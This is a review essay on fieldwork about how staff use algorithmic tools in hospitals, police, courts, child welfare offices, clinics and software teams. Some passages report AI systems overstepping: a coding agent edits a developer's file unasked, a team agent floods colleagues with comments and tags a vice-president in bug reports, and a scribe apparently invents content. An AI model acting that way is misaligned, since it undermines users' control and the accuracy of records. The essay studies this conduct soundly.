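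An alert began when the software gave a patient a risk score. The hospital's rapid response nurses then passed the score to a doctor in the emergency department, who decided what to do. Elish and Watkins found that passing on the score took considerable skill. A nurse had to tell a doctor, who ranked above her and might already have examined the patient, that a computer's score was cause for concern. The doctor might resent it if she was too insistent, or not act if she was too casual. So the nurses thought strategically about how to present the scores, and they managed the doctors' feelings as well as their own.

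Elish and Watkins use the term "repair work" for mending the working relationships that a new system breaks in a hospital. Some of these relationships have to be mended before the system can do what its designers intended. The work is social and often leaves no record. At Duke, nurses did most of it. Elish and Watkins argue that people tend to undervalue this work because they associate innovation with those who build a system. Forsythe had found something similar among the builders of expert systems.

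Repair work and workarounds can look alike because staff do both without instructions, but repair work helps the system work. A Duke nurse who waited for a quiet moment to call a doctor was helping Sepsis Watch succeed, while a Thai nurse who advised a patient not to join the study was working around the software.

This complicates any report that such a system works. Suppose a hospital's records show that patients now get antibiotics an hour sooner after an alert. The records may include the times of the alert and the drug but nothing about the nurse's calls to persuade the doctor. A second hospital that reads the report may buy the software without giving its nurses time for those calls, get no improvement, and conclude that the software does not suit its patients.

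Every new system in a hospital needs this kind of adjustment, whether or not it involves AI, which strengthens the case for planning the work and paying for it. It is less clear whether the effort fades as doctors get used to the scores. Repair work may be a temporary part of introducing the system, like training, or it may be a permanent job that the hospital has created without formally recognizing it. A study of how one hospital introduced one system cannot show which is true, so researchers would have to return years later to find out.

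Elish and Watkins also cannot show whether Sepsis Watch saved lives, because they did not set out to measure that. Data on deaths and treatment times could show whether patients did better after the system arrived, but could not separate the effects of the software, the nurses, the doctors and anything else the hospital changed at the time. Their fieldwork suggests a more informative comparison, in which the nurses pass on the scores as usual in some weeks and the software sends them straight to the doctors in others. If patients did equally well either way, the nurses' calls would matter less than the fieldwork implies.

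### Three radiology departments

Deep-learning tools usually give a result without the reasons a doctor could ask a colleague for. Researchers call this opacity. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied how specialists handle such results at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside.

The researchers' fieldwork began in January 2019 and lasted ten months. They spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses, and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists were training students and junior doctors, so they often explained their reasoning aloud, which helped the researchers. The researchers also read the technical papers and regulatory filings on each tool. US rules did not let an approved tool keep learning, so the software stayed the same during the study.

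Three departments each had a tool based on neural networks. All three tools had good published results, but none explained its output. The radiologists were supposed to form their own opinion before looking at the tool's output, and in each department the two differed more often than not.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the radiologist examined | CT scans, as stacks of thin slices that can be viewed in many ways | Mammograms, as four flat and four three-dimensional images | One x-ray of the hand, compared with pictures in a textbook |
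| Main worry before seeing the tool's result | Missing a nodule, a small growth that may be cancer | Whether an abnormality was malignant | Little; most found the task simple |
| What the tool supplied | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes around suspected cancers | An age in years and months, already entered in the report |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Investigate, then accept or overrule the tool | Glance at the area, then dismiss the mark | Look at the same x-ray again, then keep the original answer |

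Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses because of the tool. When it marked a spot they had not, they enlarged the area, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast, and compared older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices". The radiologists never learned why the tool had marked a spot, but they could check whether the mark was correct. One radiologist found three unexpected marks, rejected one, and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the tool failed to load for another, she messaged a technician, then telephoned, and worked on a different case while she waited.

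The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day, spending under three minutes on each case. Their tool often marked old scars and harmless calcium deposits, so they learned to dismiss its marks quickly. It also gave them little help with their hardest question, which was whether an abnormality was dangerous. They could often find abnormalities themselves, and one radiologist said the tool just "points an area out and leaves you to figure it out".

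The bone-age tool had matched radiologists in over 95 per cent of published test cases, but at Urbanside its answer roughly agreed with the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. The published tests counted agreement on whether a child's bones were normal for the child's age, while the radiologists at Urbanside also saw the tool's exact age estimate. They worked in whole years because their textbook had one picture for each year, but the tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. None of them could say what the extra eight months looked like on an x-ray. They had only a single x-ray to look at and no further evidence, so they generally kept their own answer.

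### Why only one department used its tool

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why the lung radiologists behaved differently. The tool reduced an uncertainty that troubled these radiologists, they had enough time to check its marks, and CT scans gave them plenty to check the marks against. The researchers also looked for simpler explanations, but found that senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways and that all three departments had positive attitudes to new technology.

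These reasons are plausible, but three departments are too few to separate them. The lung radiologists had the advantage on all three counts, so any one of the reasons might have been enough. The tools also differed, despite their similar published results. If the breast tool produced more useless marks than the lung tool, the breast radiologists may have learned, correctly, to ignore it. Researchers could give some of the breast radiologists ten minutes a case and see whether they begin to investigate the marks.

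All three tools had strong published results, but in two departments those results persuaded almost nobody to change a diagnosis. The fieldwork therefore rules out the common view that tools don't need to explain their outputs as long as users can see that they perform well. A leader of AI research at Urbanside had expressed this view to the researchers.

It is less clear whether ignoring the tools harmed anyone. The researchers did not have patients' long-term results, so they could not tell which diagnoses were correct. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back for more images because of a spot that the tool had not marked, and a colleague later judged the spot benign. Paying more attention to the tool might have spared the patient the second visit. But the colleague could have been wrong, and a specialist who always dismissed spots the tool had not marked would eventually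 miss a cancer.

Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when experts do not really engage with a tool, having a human in charge is close to automation. That describes people who accept every result without thinking, which is the usual fear about human oversight. But in the breast and bone-age departments they studied, radiologists mostly ignored the tool. This was closer to working without AI, with an extra step. The difference matters for safety because people who accept everything need reasons to doubt the tool, while people who ignore everything need to see when it is worth their attention.

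Radiologists in all three departments opened the results, so a log of clicks, like the log of cleared warnings on the invented ward, would not have shown which remedy a department needed.

More explanation might help in some departments. The bone-age software could have produced maps of the parts of the x-ray that most influenced its answer, but Urbanside had not installed that feature. Current language models, including those that write clinical notes, can attach a written reason to any result, but somebody still has to read the reason and compare it with the image. The lung radiologists considered this kind of checking worth the extra time, but a breast radiologist with less than three minutes for each patient would have to take that time from the next patient.

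## Fieldwork in police forces, courts and welfare offices

People scored by the police, a court or a welfare office usually have nowhere else to go, whereas patients who distrust a hospital's software can sometimes go to another hospital. Some people never learn that they were scored. For example, when a child protection agency decides not to investigate a report, the family often doesn't know that there was one, according to *Better Together* (2025), a study of one such agency in the United States.

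People scored by software depend on the official who reads the score. Police officers, judges and social workers have discretion, meaning the rules leave them some room to decide each case. Agencies that introduce scoring software often promise that the official will still make the decision, an arrangement known as human oversight or having a "human in the loop". Fieldworkers have watched what officials do in this role.

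### Police officers and judges

The sociologist Sarah Brayne studied the Los Angeles Police Department from 2013 to 2018 through interviews, participant observation and ride-alongs, according to the Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020). The police used software from companies such as Palantir and PredPol, which combined crime reports, arrest records, licence-plate readings and other data. Angèle Christin of Stanford University did fieldwork on three American criminal courts and one French one, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). Many courts use scores that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime or fail to return for trial.

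Brayne and Christin later compared a large police department with a mid-sized criminal court. In both places, supporters of the software argued that it was more objective and efficient than an individual's judgement, and staff resisted it in similar ways.

The simplest way to resist the risk scores was to ignore them, as many judges and prosecutors did. One former prosecutor told Christin, "I'd prefer to look at actual behaviors." In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Christin also describes foot-dragging, open criticism and gaming, or manipulating a system to get a desired result. Suppose a probation officer has to record whether a defendant has stable housing, and the man has been sleeping on his brother's sofa for a year. Either answer is defensible, but "yes" gives a lower score, so an officer who thinks the man should go home will be tempted to choose it.

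Police officers had another reason to obscure the data, because their managers could use similar technology to watch them. *New Book Scrutinizes Data-Driven Policing*, in Criminal Legal News, reports that police unions objected to the tracking of officers. Some officers have interfered with the antennae on their patrol cars so that managers could not hear their conversations.

Brayne and Christin concluded that the software moved discretion to less visible places rather than removing it. In the invented case, the probation officer has made part of the bail decision alone at a desk. The judge sees a number, and the defence lawyer, who could have argued about the sofa in open court, may never hear about it.

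Brayne and Christin found similar resistance among judges and patrol officers, even though a judge can openly say that she ignores a score and a patrol officer has to obey orders. This makes an explanation specific to one workplace less likely. Other evidence from American courts suggests that judges often ignore such tools. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania had overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. In Kentucky, bail scores changed judges' decisions at first, but more than half of the effect had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). A fieldworker who visited only in the first few months would have seen judges follow the scores more than they did later.

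Researchers disagree about why judges ignore the scores. *Ghosting the Machine* disputes the view, which it attributes to Brayne and Christin among others, that judges do so because they distrust algorithms or fear automation. Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool, and much of the disuse came from how the courts were organised, including counties' different customs for investigating defendants before sentencing. A state could publish how a tool works to reduce distrust, but that would do little in a county where the tool does not fit the way the court prepares for sentencing.

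Uneven use is also a problem for defendants. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) notes that qualitative studies consistently find court staff divided over the scores, with some using them more than others. Two people with the same score can therefore be treated differently because they came before different judges, which the scores were supposed to prevent.

### The Dutch intelligence officers

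Los Angeles officers and American judges mostly resisted the software from outside, but in the Netherlands, the staff assigned to pass on an algorithm's predictions ended up replacing those predictions. *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month ethnography of how the Dutch police introduced a learning algorithm to predict crime. Intelligence officers had to translate its output for police managers, but the model was opaque, and nobody could connect what it computed to what the managers needed to know.

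The intelligence officers began as messengers, who passed on the algorithm's predictions. They then became interpreters, who said what the predictions might mean, and finally curators, who chose what the managers saw. By the end they were substituting their own judgement for the predictions.

An invented example shows how one role could lead to the next. The model predicts burglaries in a certain street on Thursday evening, and a manager asks why before she will send a patrol. The prediction comes without a reason, so the intelligence officer looks for one and finds that a convicted burglar has just moved in nearby. The following week he can't find a reason for a prediction about a different street. He knows the manager would ask for one, so he leaves the prediction out and suggests a street that he is worried about himself.

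Each step is reasonable, and an officer who knows the district may well remove some absurd predictions. But the predictions he can't explain include any that would have told the police something new. If burglaries fall, the police may credit the algorithm and buy more of it, even though the managers were following an experienced colleague. To find out whether he chose better than the model, someone would have to compare his choices and the model's with later crimes, which is difficult because the police record more crime where they patrol.

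The nurses at Duke did repair work to get a score to a doctor who might not want it, but the score stayed the same. In the Dutch case the content changed, yet a log of messages between the intelligence officers and their managers would look much like a log of the nurses' calls.

Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman (2020), in *Predictive policing ontcijferd*, look beyond the intelligence officers and trace a Dutch prediction system from the data scientist, whose design choices affect both its inputs and outputs, to officers on the street, who may not take the predictions seriously. Discretion of this kind can be useful. *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing* finds that predictive software need not distance the police from the community, because so much depends on how officers use its output.

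### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

None of these studies could show how often staff were right to overrule the software, but an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers get closer to an answer.

People who suspect child abuse or neglect can call Allegheny County's hotline. A call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, screeners and supervisors have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on hundreds of items in public records, such as criminal history and past contact with welfare services. One model estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home, and another estimates how likely the child is to be reported again. The tool converts these estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and shows the highest score of any child in the case. If the removal score is 18 or more, it displays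 "mandatory screen-in". Staff can still close the case, but only with a supervisor's approval.

For some time after the launch, faulty database queries returned zeros for information that existed. Most scores were correct or nearly correct, but some were badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what staff did. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores as an experiment would have been unethical. They analysed 11,802 referrals, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

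| Referrals | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| All, both before and after the tool arrived | About 45% |
| Shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Shown as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | Around 30% |

Staff did not follow the tool blindly. When it gave a family a middling score that should have been higher, they were about twice as likely to investigate as they were for other families with scores in the same range. Those investigations led to services for more than half of the families, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so staff seem to have had some basis for their extra concern.

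Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57 of every 100 families whom the tool had flagged by mistake. Some of these investigations may still have been warranted, because a family whose score should have been 17 could have serious problems. But the rate is above the average for all referrals, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates below the highest scores.

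"Wrong" here means that the score differed from what the model should have calculated, not that it was a bad prediction about the child. A screener who never looked at the score would therefore seem to be correcting it, because she would base her decision on the family's real history in the county's records. Staff as a whole did pay attention to the tool. Once they had it, they investigated 71 per cent of the cases that a correct score would have made mandatory, up from 58 per cent. But the records can't show whether a particular screener spotted a wrong score or just read the file.

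### Watching the call screeners

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the hotline office twice, about five years after the tool came into use. They spent 37.5 hours there, observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Only 7 of the 32 calls they watched led to a recommendation made with the tool, though they also saw supervisors make 14 decisions with it. This is little fieldwork, even compared with the shorter hospital studies.

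The study showed how staff decided when to disagree with the tool's scores. In one case a parent had a criminal record but nothing new in ten years, and the screener judged that the old offences no longer mattered. In another, the score seemed to be high because the records included a father who was in prison and had no contact with the child. Several families had high scores mainly because of repeated reports, which the screeners thought came from separated parents reporting each other. Staff also chose to investigate a case with a low score because they were worried that a relative was visiting the child, which the tool's data could not have shown.

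Kawakami and colleagues say their observations support what De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected, that staff compare the score with information from elsewhere. Each study makes the other more believable, because the analysis of records covers thousands of decisions but can't show anyone's reasons, while the observations show the reasons but only in a few cases.

The agreement has limits. The county had fixed the fault in the database queries before Kawakami's team watched the screeners, so nobody saw a screener catch one of the wrong scores it produced. Screeners could have caught many of those scores by reading the family's records. The screeners Kawakami's team watched often had the harder task of judging, from a telephone call, facts that no record contained.

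The observations also showed that most staff could not say what data the tool used, and one screener asked the interviewer how it worked. The county had told them little so that they could not game the tool. They taught themselves by betting on what score a family would get and discussing surprising results across the office. People can learn how a tool behaves this way, but they can also form false beliefs about it.

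De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that learning the job without a score might have helped the original staff, and they asked whether newer staff would do as well. By the time of the fieldwork, four of the nine screeners had never worked in the position without the tool. Nobody appears to have compared the two groups, although the county's records probably contain enough data to do so.

### Who takes the blame

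Elish, who studied Sepsis Watch with Watkins, calls one danger of such jobs the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and the people responsible for it.

An Allegheny supervisor could easily end up in this position. If she closes a case with a score of 19 and the child is later hurt, the file shows that she overruled a warning. If a wrong score leads her to investigate a blameless family, the file shows that a human made the decision. The county had a sensible reason for keeping the model's details from her, but she is still answerable for a score she can't check.

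Fear of blame could also distort oversight, because following a high score is easier to defend than ignoring it. Kawakami and colleagues found that pressure from the organisation affected how far staff relied on the tool, whatever they thought of its quality. But the concept fits Allegheny only in part, since staff could overrule the tool and often did. An agency's disciplinary files could show whether staff get into more trouble for a bad outcome after overruling a score than after following it.

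### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that their results show the risks of full automation and the value of letting staff contradict the tool. This is fair, because if the county had investigated every family with a mandatory flag, it would have investigated all of those flagged by mistake instead of 57 per cent of them. But the results fall far short of showing that a system is safe because a human makes the final decision.

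The Allegheny screeners could hear the caller, read the original records and close a case if a supervisor agreed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that earlier training and access to the records probably helped, but they could not vary these conditions to test this. Someone who sees only the score has no comparable way to find an error in it, even with full authority to overrule the score.

People also make errors. *Judging Risk* reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial department's recommendations to release defendants as much as 66 per cent of the time. A federal court found that the county's bail decisions, all made by humans, were arbitrary in practice and violated the constitution.

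The evidence is mixed on whether staff discretion reduces racial inequality. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the Allegheny tool alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than the staff did. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) quotes a worker who said that a prison term from a decade earlier had no bearing on a family's present situation, which may help explain the difference. But in a study of Kentucky bail decisions that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, judges overruled low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap. The effect of discretion therefore has to be measured for each agency.

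Officials also have good reason not to ignore these tools. *Better Together* reports a field experiment in which giving child protection staff a machine-learning tool reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 per cent and narrowed racial disparities. This is stronger evidence of benefit than any of the fieldwork provides, because it measures what happened to children. It suggests that staff who disregard a good tool may be leaving some children in danger. But the experiment compared staff who had the tool with staff who didn't, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on their freedom to overrule it.

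It is more useful for an agency to know whether its staff overrule the tool more often when it is wrong. In Allegheny, staff closed 43 per cent of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake and fewer than 34 per cent of those it had flagged correctly, a real but modest difference. If an agency found no difference, its staff might still be overruling the tool, but their discretion would add little protection against its errors.

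### Why agencies abandon these tools

Sometimes an agency stops using a tool. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that people considered harmful, in government and business. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems. The researchers built a timeline for each case from news reports, court documents and other public sources.

The campaigns tended to go through six phases, often out of order. People discovered that a system existed or did harm, gathered evidence, spread the word, and argued with the system's owners. The owners decided what to do, and the last phase was the system's "death" and its aftermath. Discovery could take a long time. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for over a year before the public knew, and students then used a records request to show that the city had not meaningfully consulted the affected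 communities.

Organisations dropped most of the abandoned systems by choice, usually without giving a public reason, and publicity seems to have mattered a great deal. Oregon's human services department had been running a child-welfare screening pilot for four years when the Associated Press published a story about such tools. A US senator asked the department about racial bias, and two weeks after the story the department decided to end the pilot. The Intercept (2021) reports that after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, cities including Santa Cruz, New Orleans and Oakland variously banned predictive policing, facial recognition and voice recognition.

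Campaigners who had to go to court waited much longer. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received, and nobody could tell one recipient why. Getting rid of the algorithm took three years. Lawyers spent 2,000 hours on a similar case in Idaho. The Dutch childcare-benefits and Australian Robodebt scandals, in which governments wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people, also went on for years.

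These 40 cases can't show how often agencies abandon tools, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases with a campaign and plenty of public documents. A tool that judges quietly ignore is unlikely to prompt either, and it may stay in place because it has so little effect. A tool can also be harder to investigate when the public can reach it only through an official. Large audits, in which outsiders feed a system many cases and study its outputs, were among the most effective tactics, but outsiders could not run them on a tool that only a social worker could operate.

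Abandoning a system often did little for the people it had already affected. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners did not review past decisions. Companies that lost a contract in one city often kept selling the same product in others.

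## Fieldwork on chatbots and AI agents in daily use

Researchers watched Allegheny's call screeners use their tool in one office, where using it was part of the job. General-purpose chatbots are harder to observe because people use the same product for cover letters, school essays and software, often on a private phone or in a browser tab they close when someone walks past. The company behind the chatbot can also change the model halfway through a study.

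These chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. The same kind of model runs agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, such as editing files and running tests. Researchers can most easily observe both in a clinic or a software team, where people work in a set place at set times. Companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or romance, are much harder to observe.

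### Doctors who no longer type

An ambient scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor then corrects and files. Shand and Morris (2026) report in *Ambient voice technology in health care* that general practices, outpatient clinics and emergency departments in England are adopting these tools.

In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family doctors in and around Toronto between September and November 2024. Two researchers sat in on appointments with five of the doctors, for up to four hours each. The other twelve talked the researchers through a typical visit, sharing their screens where they could. Between them, the doctors had used six scribe products. Most of the findings come from interviews.

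Fourteen of the 17 doctors were satisfied with their scribe. Because they didn't have to type, they could look at the patient, and one said her mental health patients felt more heard. Many let patients jump from one complaint to another, because the software sorted the note by problem afterwards. The researchers also saw several doctors describe an examination aloud so that the microphone would pick it up, which told patients more about what was going on. The doctors thought patients liked this, but the researchers didn't interview any patients.

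Notes made from audio leave out whatever nobody says aloud. Patients point at a knee and say it hurts "here", and the audio doesn't capture where they pointed. One doctor discussed weight loss with a woman whose cancer had spread. Both knew about the cancer but neither mentioned it, so the note left it out.

The software can also overemphasize things people do say. One patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe's note listed it as the main diagnosis. The paper presents this as an example of what the researchers observed, and the doctor was one of the five they shadowed, but it doesn't state that they were in the room. The doctor had to notice the mistake after the visit, with no notes of their own to compare it with. Another doctor said that when a draft contained something unfamiliar, it was "50/50" whether the patient had said it and the doctor had missed it, or the scribe had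 made it up.

So the work moved from writing to checking. Most doctors in Toronto still thought the change was worthwhile, but a study in the English Midlands had more sceptical findings. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, 2026) describes a pilot that researchers evaluated between January and October 2025. They interviewed 45 people, including doctors, secretaries, managers and vendors, and watched 29 consultations over 16 hours in two general practices and two hospital clinics. Some clinicians had a scribe built into the electronic record, while others used a separate one on a phone.

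Many clinicians spent a lot of time between appointments cutting irrelevant detail and adding what the software had missed, such as the dose of a medicine. Secretaries did some of this work too, so a hospital that timed only its doctors would overestimate the saving. The editing cancelled out the gains, and nobody in the pilot wanted the built-in version introduced everywhere yet, although most expected it to improve. The follow-up came about a month after the start, too soon to know whether practice would reduce the editing. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarises a comparison in which a scribe saved about 46 seconds per patient but clinicians did more work on records after hours.

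The English observers confirmed doctors' reports that the scribe changed how they spoke. A general practitioner described speaking as if there were "a ghost in the room", and an observer in a hospital clinic noted a clinician talking "somewhat mechanically at times" to both the patient and the scribe.

Doctors in both countries also reported remembering less. One in Toronto used to reread last month's note and recall the whole visit within 15 seconds, but could not do this with the scribe's notes. The same doctor had relied on typing as a check, because a short note was a sign that they had forgotten to ask something. Only five of the 17 mentioned poorer recall, and nobody tested it. If they are right, better transcription would not solve the problem, because the doctor would still not have written the note.

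According to Cresswell, many clinicians were already using AI scribes unofficially and pasting the results into patients' records by hand, which created safety risks, and vendors were offering clinicians free use in the hope of later sales. Hidden use like this is hard to count because the people doing it have a good reason not to volunteer for a study. It can also distort comparisons, since a hospital that measures its doctors before and after it buys a scribe may find little change if half of them were already using one.

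### Developers who watch the agent work

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers between August and October 2025. Each developer spent 45 minutes on a task they chose, thinking aloud while two researchers watched over Zoom. Most used Cursor or Claude Code, two popular tools for coding with agents, running models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

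The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and accept the result without much review. None of the 13 worked this way. Nine checked every change the agent made. According to the paper, all nine were working in areas they knew, though its lists are inconsistent about one of them. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and checked whether the program ran properly, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software components.

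This is good evidence that skilled people can supervise an agent closely, but much weaker evidence that they usually do. The sessions total less than ten hours, and most people would check more carefully with two researchers on the call. The models are also more than a year old, and developers may check a newer one less carefully after seeing it get fifty changes right.

The thirteenth developer, whom the paper calls P12, used the agent differently. He had nine years' experience but did not know the program he was tidying up, so he made the changes himself and asked the agent to explain how the parts fitted together. He said "Well, that's not nice" when the agent, without being told to, altered a file he was editing.

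He responded to the edit as bad manners, as he might have if a colleague had reached over and typed on his keyboard. His remark doesn't show that he thought the agent meant any harm, since people say similar things to printers. But he had assumed that he and the agent had a division of labour, and the edit broke it. If the researchers hadn't been listening, they wouldn't have known that he had wanted an explanation and got a change instead.

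The developers said many good things about agents. In a survey of 99 other developers, respondents rated their enjoyment of working with agents at 5.1 out of 6 on average, and one who was on disability said agents had made it possible to code again. The survey recruited people through AI projects online, so their enthusiasm is to be expected. Respondents also reported having to modify the agent's code about half the time.

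Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting what an AI produces. They sent engineers two questionnaires six months apart, and 95 answered both. Questionnaires can show that engineers believe their jobs have changed, but not what they look at or skip when they check code.

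Supervision depends on knowing what good code looks like, and people have traditionally learned this by writing it, so many worry about juniors. *From Junior to Senior* (2026) gave ten junior engineers a debugging task and had senior engineers review the prompts the juniors had typed to the AI. The reviews let a senior see how a junior had approached a problem, which often can't be seen in finished code. The paper recommends that seniors deliberately pass on their intuition and judgement. But a single task can't show that anyone has lost a skill or failed to gain one. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same juniors for several years and sometimes watch them work without the tool.

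Beginners also benefit from AI tools. *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025) reports observations from a hackathon, an event where teams build software in a day or two. The observers found that the tools helped people from different disciplines work together and produce prototypes quickly, but that the web applications all looked much alike.

### An agent in the team chat

An agent shared by a whole team can create work for people who never asked it for anything. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, which more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. It could read shared documents, file bug reports, schedule meetings and send messages without being asked. The evidence comes only from interviews with 17 people from 11 teams, held in June and July 2026. Some of the paper's authors built the agent, but separate researchers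 chose the participants and analysed the interviews.

Opinions of the agent differed widely. One person called it a "lifesaver". Another was pleased when it nudged two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel into a side conversation. But it also treated old drafts as current. One morning a team found many comments from the agent about contradictions between different versions of the same documents, and developers stopped work to deal with them. On another team, it tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports.

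Staff cleaned up the agent's mistakes, and some moved sensitive conversations about hiring to places where it could not read them. They were hiding their work from the tool rather than hiding their use of it. Much of this effort, like the nurses' calls at Duke, would be missing from the system's logs.

Some users attributed feelings to the agent. When an engineering lead told it in a team channel to stop talking, it replied in a private message that it would rather get such feedback privately. The lead shared a screenshot, and a colleague who described the incident to the interviewers concluded, "It has a feeling." The designers had instructed the agent to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate. Other users found the same behaviour false or unsettling, and one called it "entirely a veneer".

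This story is more striking than P12's remark about his file, but the evidence for it is weaker. Nobody on the research team saw the exchange, and the colleague may have been half joking. Interviews also can't show how often the agent went wrong. The interviewers asked each person to recall a time when it had a negative effect, so they were bound to collect accounts of bad experiences. The agent sent more than 11,000 replies during the five months. Observing one team for a few weeks would help to show how many of those replies caused trouble and how long people spent fixing it.

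### Companion chatbots

Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, began in 2017, reportedly as a memorial to its co-founder's dead friend. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) cites research that such apps can reduce loneliness and improve wellbeing, and that some Replika users say they love their companions and discuss marriage. The evidence about companion apps here comes from what users say, post or choose to share, not from researchers directly observing them. *Digital Companionship* (2025), for example, surveyed 101 users of Replika and 101 of ChatGPT, who all used the product for more than three hours a week.

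Interviews can show what a chatbot companion means to someone, but they can't reliably establish how long the person talked to it last night, what it said when they tried to stop, or whether they were already lonely when they started using it. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) partly addresses this by combining interviews with an optional diary. For a week, participants could answer written prompts by posting screenshots of relevant messages from their chat history to a private online board.

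Screenshots preserve the chatbot's exact words, which matters when researchers are studying how it responds to a person who wants to leave. But participants decide what to share. Suppose a woman remembers that her companion chatbot begged her not to go. Her screenshot may confirm this but leave out the messages just before it, in which she asked the chatbot to play a jealous boyfriend. A researcher would learn more by scrolling up with her, though many people would understandably refuse.

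A companion chatbot can also change overnight, as Replika did in February 2023 when it removed erotic roleplay after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, reports that users described grief and betrayal, and that moderators posted suicide prevention resources. The posts are valuable because people wrote them at the time, without a researcher's prompting, but they leave out users who were relieved, didn't care, or were too upset to post.

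### Reaching private use and changing systems

*From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues, 2026) describes fieldwork at Apuliasoft, a software company of about 45 people in Bari, Italy. A researcher planned to sit with developers and watch them use chatbots, but this proved impractical because the developers could work from home. Instead, in November and December 2024, developers opened their chat histories in eleven individual sessions and went through them with the researcher, who also noted informal conversations around the company.

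A chat history is more complete than a developer's memory because it includes the questions the developer was embarrassed to have asked, but it doesn't show what the developer did with the answers. The company had no rules about chatbots, so its developers had little to hide. At a firm that banned them, developers might show researchers only the histories on their work accounts. The team's later survey of 154 developers at small and medium-sized Italian firms found that their intention to keep using AI depended on how productive, enjoyable and easy they found it, while colleagues and company support made no significant difference. That fits a habit people develop largely by themselves, and it suggests that researchers watching a team's meetings would miss much of it.

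Screen recordings can show both an AI's answer and what the user does with it. *Vibe coding* (2025) used about 35 hours of videos that programmers had already published, and analysed the best 8.5 hours. The programmers spoke their thoughts aloud while the screen showed each prompt and result. Using published videos is cheap and avoids negotiating access. But these programmers were skilled and performing for an audience, so their videos are little help in understanding what beginners do when they get stuck.

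Fieldwork is harder when the system changes during the study. In *Working Through Representation* (2026), seven experienced users spent three months with a workspace for people and agents that the researchers had built. The researchers let users connect their own agents in the fourth week, and gave those agents more power to change the workspace between the seventh and ninth weeks. A complaint from week two and praise from week ten are therefore about different products. These researchers knew when the system changed, but a fieldworker studying a commercial chatbot can usually do no more than record the date and version with each observation. Huang, Reyna and colleagues listed the models each developer used, though one developer's entry is only "auto", the setting that lets the software choose the model.

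Visiting several sites helps researchers distinguish the effects of the tool from the effects of the place. In the English study, observers at one general practice saw that doctors already wrote their notes quickly during the appointment, so a scribe could save them little time. Hospital doctors wanted longer and more detailed records.

It also helps to follow a product from the people who build it to the people who will take it over. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) reports fieldwork at a Norwegian bank and insurer with about 2,300 employees, where researchers interviewed staff and observed meetings from October 2025 to March 2026. They studied the team developing the AI and a permanent team that would later take over one of that team's products. The fieldwork ended before the handover, one of the points where Gill found that expert systems had failed.

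## Fieldwork among the people who build AI and work on its safety

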